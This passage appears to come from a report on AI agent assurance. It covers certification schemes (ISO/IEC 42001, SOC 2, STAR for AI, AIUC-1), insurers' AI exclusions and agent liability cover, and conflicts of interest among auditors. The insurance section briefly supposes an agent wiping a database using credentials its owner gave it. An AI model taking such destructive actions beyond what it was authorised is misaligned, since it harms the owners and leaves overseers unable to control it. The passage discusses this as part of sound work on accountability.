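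ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. It requires organisations to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions and monitor performance, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Private firms issue the certificates, not the standards body that publishes it. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes their usual cycle as a two-stage audit, yearly surveillance and recertification in year three. NovelVista, a training company, estimates about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026 but says there is no official count. For comparison, Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security.

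A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. A Type II report covers whether those controls worked over six to twelve months, as Fini's *What Is the AIUC-1 Standard* explains. That is better evidence than a single day's inspection, but the agent may fall outside the report's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells auditors to check whether such reports covered AI-specific risks.

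The Alliance runs its own programme, STAR for AI, with a public registry. Level 1 is a self-assessment (Cloud Security Alliance, *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*). When Level 2 began in November 2025, it required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score of the answers (Cloud Security Alliance, *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*). The October 2026 guide requires an ISO/IEC 27001 "and/or" an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a general security certificate may now be enough (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification*, 2026). By May 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk had submitted entries, and Microsoft and Zendesk had reached Level 2 (Security Boulevard, *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does*, 2026). Since July, the registry has also recognised AIUC-1 certificates (Lagonsin, *Cloud Security Alliance adds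 AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, 2026).

If Anthropic held all four, the company with 500 developers would still not know whether its own laptops had the sandbox on.

### What insurers want to know

Insurers have a direct interest in that question, and some have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions dated January 2026. One removes generative AI from general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the exclusion's definition of generative AI, which covers any trained model that can create text or code, so it would include most agents. In July, Verisk's Joe Lam didn't know how many insurers were using the exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's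 *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

Cyber insurance policies are often written for losses caused by an intruder, but an agent that wipes a database may be using credentials its owner gave it. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that it may be unclear whether the agent counts as an attacker and whether anyone authorised its actions. Carrier Management (2026) reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies. A dated record of what the agent was permitted to do would help settle such a claim, whether it favoured the insurer or the policyholder.

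Other insurers sell separate cover. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits from $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in November on a policy for small and medium-sized firms. AIUC links insurance to its certificate. According to The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*, customers who use a certified agent are covered through Lloyd's of London for the failures that the standard is meant to prevent.

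Insurers also look at whether agents have only the access they need and whether safeguards apply before an agent acts, according to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*. These are still goals, and a firm could simply say it meets them, as it could on Marsh McLennan's questionnaires. An insurer could instead ask for the output of a baseline scan and charge less for a good result, which would give small firms a reason to run the scan before anything went wrong.

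### Who chooses the auditor

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to work with independent external auditors. Independence is difficult to maintain when the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year.

In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a startup that sold automated compliance, had produced false evidence, written auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that approved reports without checking. According to *The Delve Scandal* by Captain Compliance, which also sells compliance services, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports used identical templates. It also describes test results that were filled in before clients had supplied any evidence. Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

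Some of these allegations would be more serious than others if true. Matching templates prove little, because honest auditors also reuse standard wording. A conclusion written before the evidence arrived would be much harder to explain. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it.

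AIUC's structure has drawn criticism, though nobody in these sources accuses it of anything similar. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor decides which agent to certify and picks the auditor. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Schellman, which says it acts only as an assessor, describes another overlap in roles, in which AIUC helps the vendor fix gaps and then tests the product.

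AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would cost their insurance business money. That is a fair point, but the strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. A young insurer may also care more about selling policies this year than about claims three years from now. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

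Most of the proposed remedies rely on buyers to check the audits. Captain Compliance says buyers should demand proof of independence and real testing from anyone who promises a SOC 2 report within days or weeks. Zeltser tells them to ask which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly test. AIUC wants every scheme to disclose its conflicts of interest, methods and limitations. A bigger change would be for the baseline's publisher to assign auditors from a pool, with vendors paying into a common fund.

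Another remedy is to have a second auditor repeat the first one's checks, which exact settings make possible. Suppose the first auditor had invented passes for 50 faulty laptops among the company's 500. A second auditor who rescanned 20 of the 500 at random, before anyone could repair them, would have an almost 90% chance of finding at least one false result. Behaviour tests cost more to repeat, and the model may have changed in the meantime, so the first auditor should keep a full record of every trial.
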